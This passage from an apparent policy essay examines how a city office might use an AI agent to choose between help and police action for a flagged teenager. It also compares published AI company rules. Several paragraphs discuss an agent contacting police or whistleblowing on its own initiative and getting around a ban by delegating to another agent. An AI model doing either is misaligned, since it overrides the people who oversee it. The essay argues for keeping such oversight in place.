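The rule limits only sanctions, so the office can still visit Theo, ask him what happened and find out who else is in danger. This answers the objection that waiting for evidence may mean waiting for the shooting. The agent can help by listing questions nobody has asked yet, though current models may need clear instructions to do so. In K-Bench, the test of conversations about suicide and other risks, Vowels and colleagues found that models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, where the lowest score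 was 22.1. The benchmark did not cover threats to others, so it can only suggest how models would handle a case like Theo's.

### Start with the least coercive action likely to work

A leaflet is less coercive than a visit from an outreach worker, but it probably wouldn't help Theo. The office should choose the least coercive action that has a reasonable chance of working, and escalate if harm is imminent.

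If Theo's sister phones to say that he has just left home with a gun to look for the man who shot him, the agent should alert the manager immediately and recommend calling the police and warning the man. Harm counts as imminent if it could happen before a milder action has time to work. A plan to attack the man next month would leave time for the outreach worker to see Theo tomorrow, but not for a course of therapy that starts in six weeks.

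Even voluntary help can widen surveillance. An outreach worker who visits every week will learn who Theo's friends are, where he sleeps and whether he uses drugs. If her notes go into a shared database, the city may learn more about him from an offer of help than from a police visit. The office can keep the notes within the service and bar anyone from using the notes or a refusal of help in a later risk score. A court could still order the service to hand over the notes, so before Theo confides in her, the worker should explain what she might have to disclose.

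### Say when no service exists

The summer scheme is closed and the main job programme takes only adults, so the office cannot offer Theo a job. The agent should tell the manager this plainly. Otherwise, the manager may send the police simply because they are available, or refer Theo to a waiting list and consider the case closed.

If the agent records every gap, the office can show the city council that, say, 40 of the 60 teenagers flagged this spring needed a job and could not get one. Liu and colleagues point out that agencies often use predictions to ration scarce resources when more resources might do more good.

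Officials may dislike having this in writing, because if someone shoots Theo again, a lawyer could use the record to show that the city knew he needed help and gave him none. That risk could discourage the office from scoring anyone, or from recording what they need. But the city would have failed to help Theo whether or not it kept a record, and without one, nobody could see how often people go without the help they need. The agent should also suggest any help that is still possible, such as a phone call every few days or a lift to his hospital appointments.

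### Name the person who decides

"Subject to human review" is too vague, because several people may each assume somebody else has checked. Ruiz can approve an offer of counselling but not a search or an arrest, so a recommendation for either of those would have to name someone who can approve it.

Sign-off can still become a formality. If Ruiz gets 120 recommendations in a four-hour afternoon, she has two minutes for each, and agreeing is quicker than opening the file. But people do not always follow software. Utah's judges often overrode the PSA, and when they did, they usually made the response harsher by demanding cash bail.

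The office can test its reviews by occasionally adding an invented file with an obvious mistake, such as an arrest that belongs to another boy with the same name. If Ruiz approves 15 of 20 such files, she needs more time or fewer cases. The office would have to remove these files before anyone acted on them.

### Tell the person and let them challenge it

Theo should know that he has been flagged, which records led to the flag, who has seen it and how to object. He may be able to correct mistakes that nobody else would notice. Perhaps he was asleep in the back of the stolen car, or the police dropped the case.

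How Theo hears about it also matters. Robert McDaniel's neighbours in Chicago saw police at his door, and he came to believe that this got him shot. The hospital outreach worker can tell Theo privately and make clear that he has not been accused of anything.

Notifying Theo can also endanger someone else. If his sister secretly told the office that he had a gun, even a reference to "information from your family" could expose her. The office should be able to withhold details that identify a source, and to delay notice if it would help someone carry out an attack or escape an urgent search. A second official should approve each exception and set a date to review it. If Theo cannot see the evidence, an independent advocate should be able to see it and challenge it for him. This protects Theo less than answering the evidence himself would, because the advocate may not know that his sister had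 a grudge or misread a message.

### Record what happened after each response

The office should record what it recommended, what Ruiz approved, what Theo accepted and what happened to him. It should do the same for people who received nothing. Without these records, it may know that its scores are accurate but not whether any of its responses help.

Outreach workers will probably visit the teenagers in the most danger, so the records alone could make useful visits look harmful. A lottery would give a fairer comparison when a programme has too few places. If 60 teenagers are equally suitable for 30 places, the office can draw names and compare the two groups later. Several cities would have to pool their results to detect an effect on shootings.

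### Evidence and values

Some of these rules would change if the facts did. Others would still apply to a perfectly accurate score.

| Rule | Rests mainly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report the two risks separately | Evidence | A combined score hides the difference, and police records miss most shooters |
| Name the action and the evidence for it | Evidence | People at high risk do not always benefit most from an action |
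| Require evidence beyond the score before a sanction | Values | People should not lose their liberty for resembling others who did harm |
| Start with the least coercive action likely to work | Both | Research can show what works, but not how much freedom to give up for safety |
| Say when no service exists | Values | The public should be able to see what its government fails to provide |
| Name the person who decides | Values | Someone should have to answer for the decision, even if software would make fewer mistakes |
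| Tell the person and allow a challenge | Values, with some evidence | Fairness requires a chance to reply, and records do contain errors |
| Record outcomes by response | Evidence | Nobody can learn which responses help without comparing them |

Someone who puts public safety first could accept every factual claim in the table and still want police to visit Theo. They would be rejecting a value judgement, so another study might not change their mind.

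### What AI companies ask of their models

An agent that can send messages could contact the police itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, does not let a model do this on its own initiative. A model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and must not act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It must stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if a further step seems to be in the user's interest, and ask for approval before doing more. In one example, where a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the peer on its own.

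Under these rules, the agent could send Theo's referral to the outreach worker if the office had authorised it to. If it thought the police should know something, it would have to tell Ruiz.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It tells Claude to rule out reporting severe misconduct to outsiders for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. It says such reporting could in principle be right once an AI had exhausted other options. It also says Claude should at least direct the user to emergency services if a life is at risk.

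The 2025 version of the Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction if two of the spec's most basic rules conflict. That is usually sensible for software that may have misunderstood, but doing nothing would be a bad outcome if Theo's sister phoned while Ruiz, who is in charge, was at lunch. The office can prevent this by authorising the agent in advance to call a duty manager at any hour, and then a deputy if nobody answers.

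OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms. That could cover Theo, even though he is not the user. But most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

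Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Some of the changes he describes would affect the city's agent. It may not get around a ban by delegating, so if it were barred from emailing the police, it could not ask another agent to do so. It should also speak up when it disagrees with a decision, so it could object if Ruiz ordered a police visit without grounds. But users can now override the rule about limiting side effects, such as the emails a model sends. The city would be wise to leave that rule in place.

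These documents give a good deal of guidance on what a model may do without permission, but none on how it should choose between a counsellor and a police visit when its user asks about someone else. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, come closer by barring customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement without human review, and from predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. But a manager who approved the poor recommendation after a quick glance could argue that she had reviewed it.

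### Guidance for police and social workers

Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, such as summarising intelligence, translating interviews and drafting witness statements. None involves choosing between help and enforcement. The closest is filling in a risk assessment from an interview, and the answers could influence that choice later. Calder and colleagues also identify 17 risks and give 42 examples of how these could affect a case. They note that British police have high-level guidance on AI but lack guidance on specific, practical risks.

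Social work has older rules that fit Theo's case better, although they were written for human social workers. The code of ethics of America's National Association of Social Workers allows them to break confidentiality when necessary to prevent serious, foreseeable and imminent harm. It also requires them to tell involuntary clients how far they can refuse a service. An office could give both rules to its agent, but the office would still have to decide what counts as imminent.

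*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for developers writing such rules and described eight open problems. It can also be unclear whether anyone tests a model against its published rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The report discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but it does not clearly show that OpenAI tested whether the model stays within its agreed scope more broadly, for example by pausing to ask for clarification when it should.

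The city could run its own test before using the agent on real cases. It could write 100 invented files like Theo's and make a copy of each that adds a credible report of a gun and a target. The agent should recommend calling the police for the copies but not for the originals. The city could then change only the boy's neighbourhood or race and check that the recommendations stay the same.
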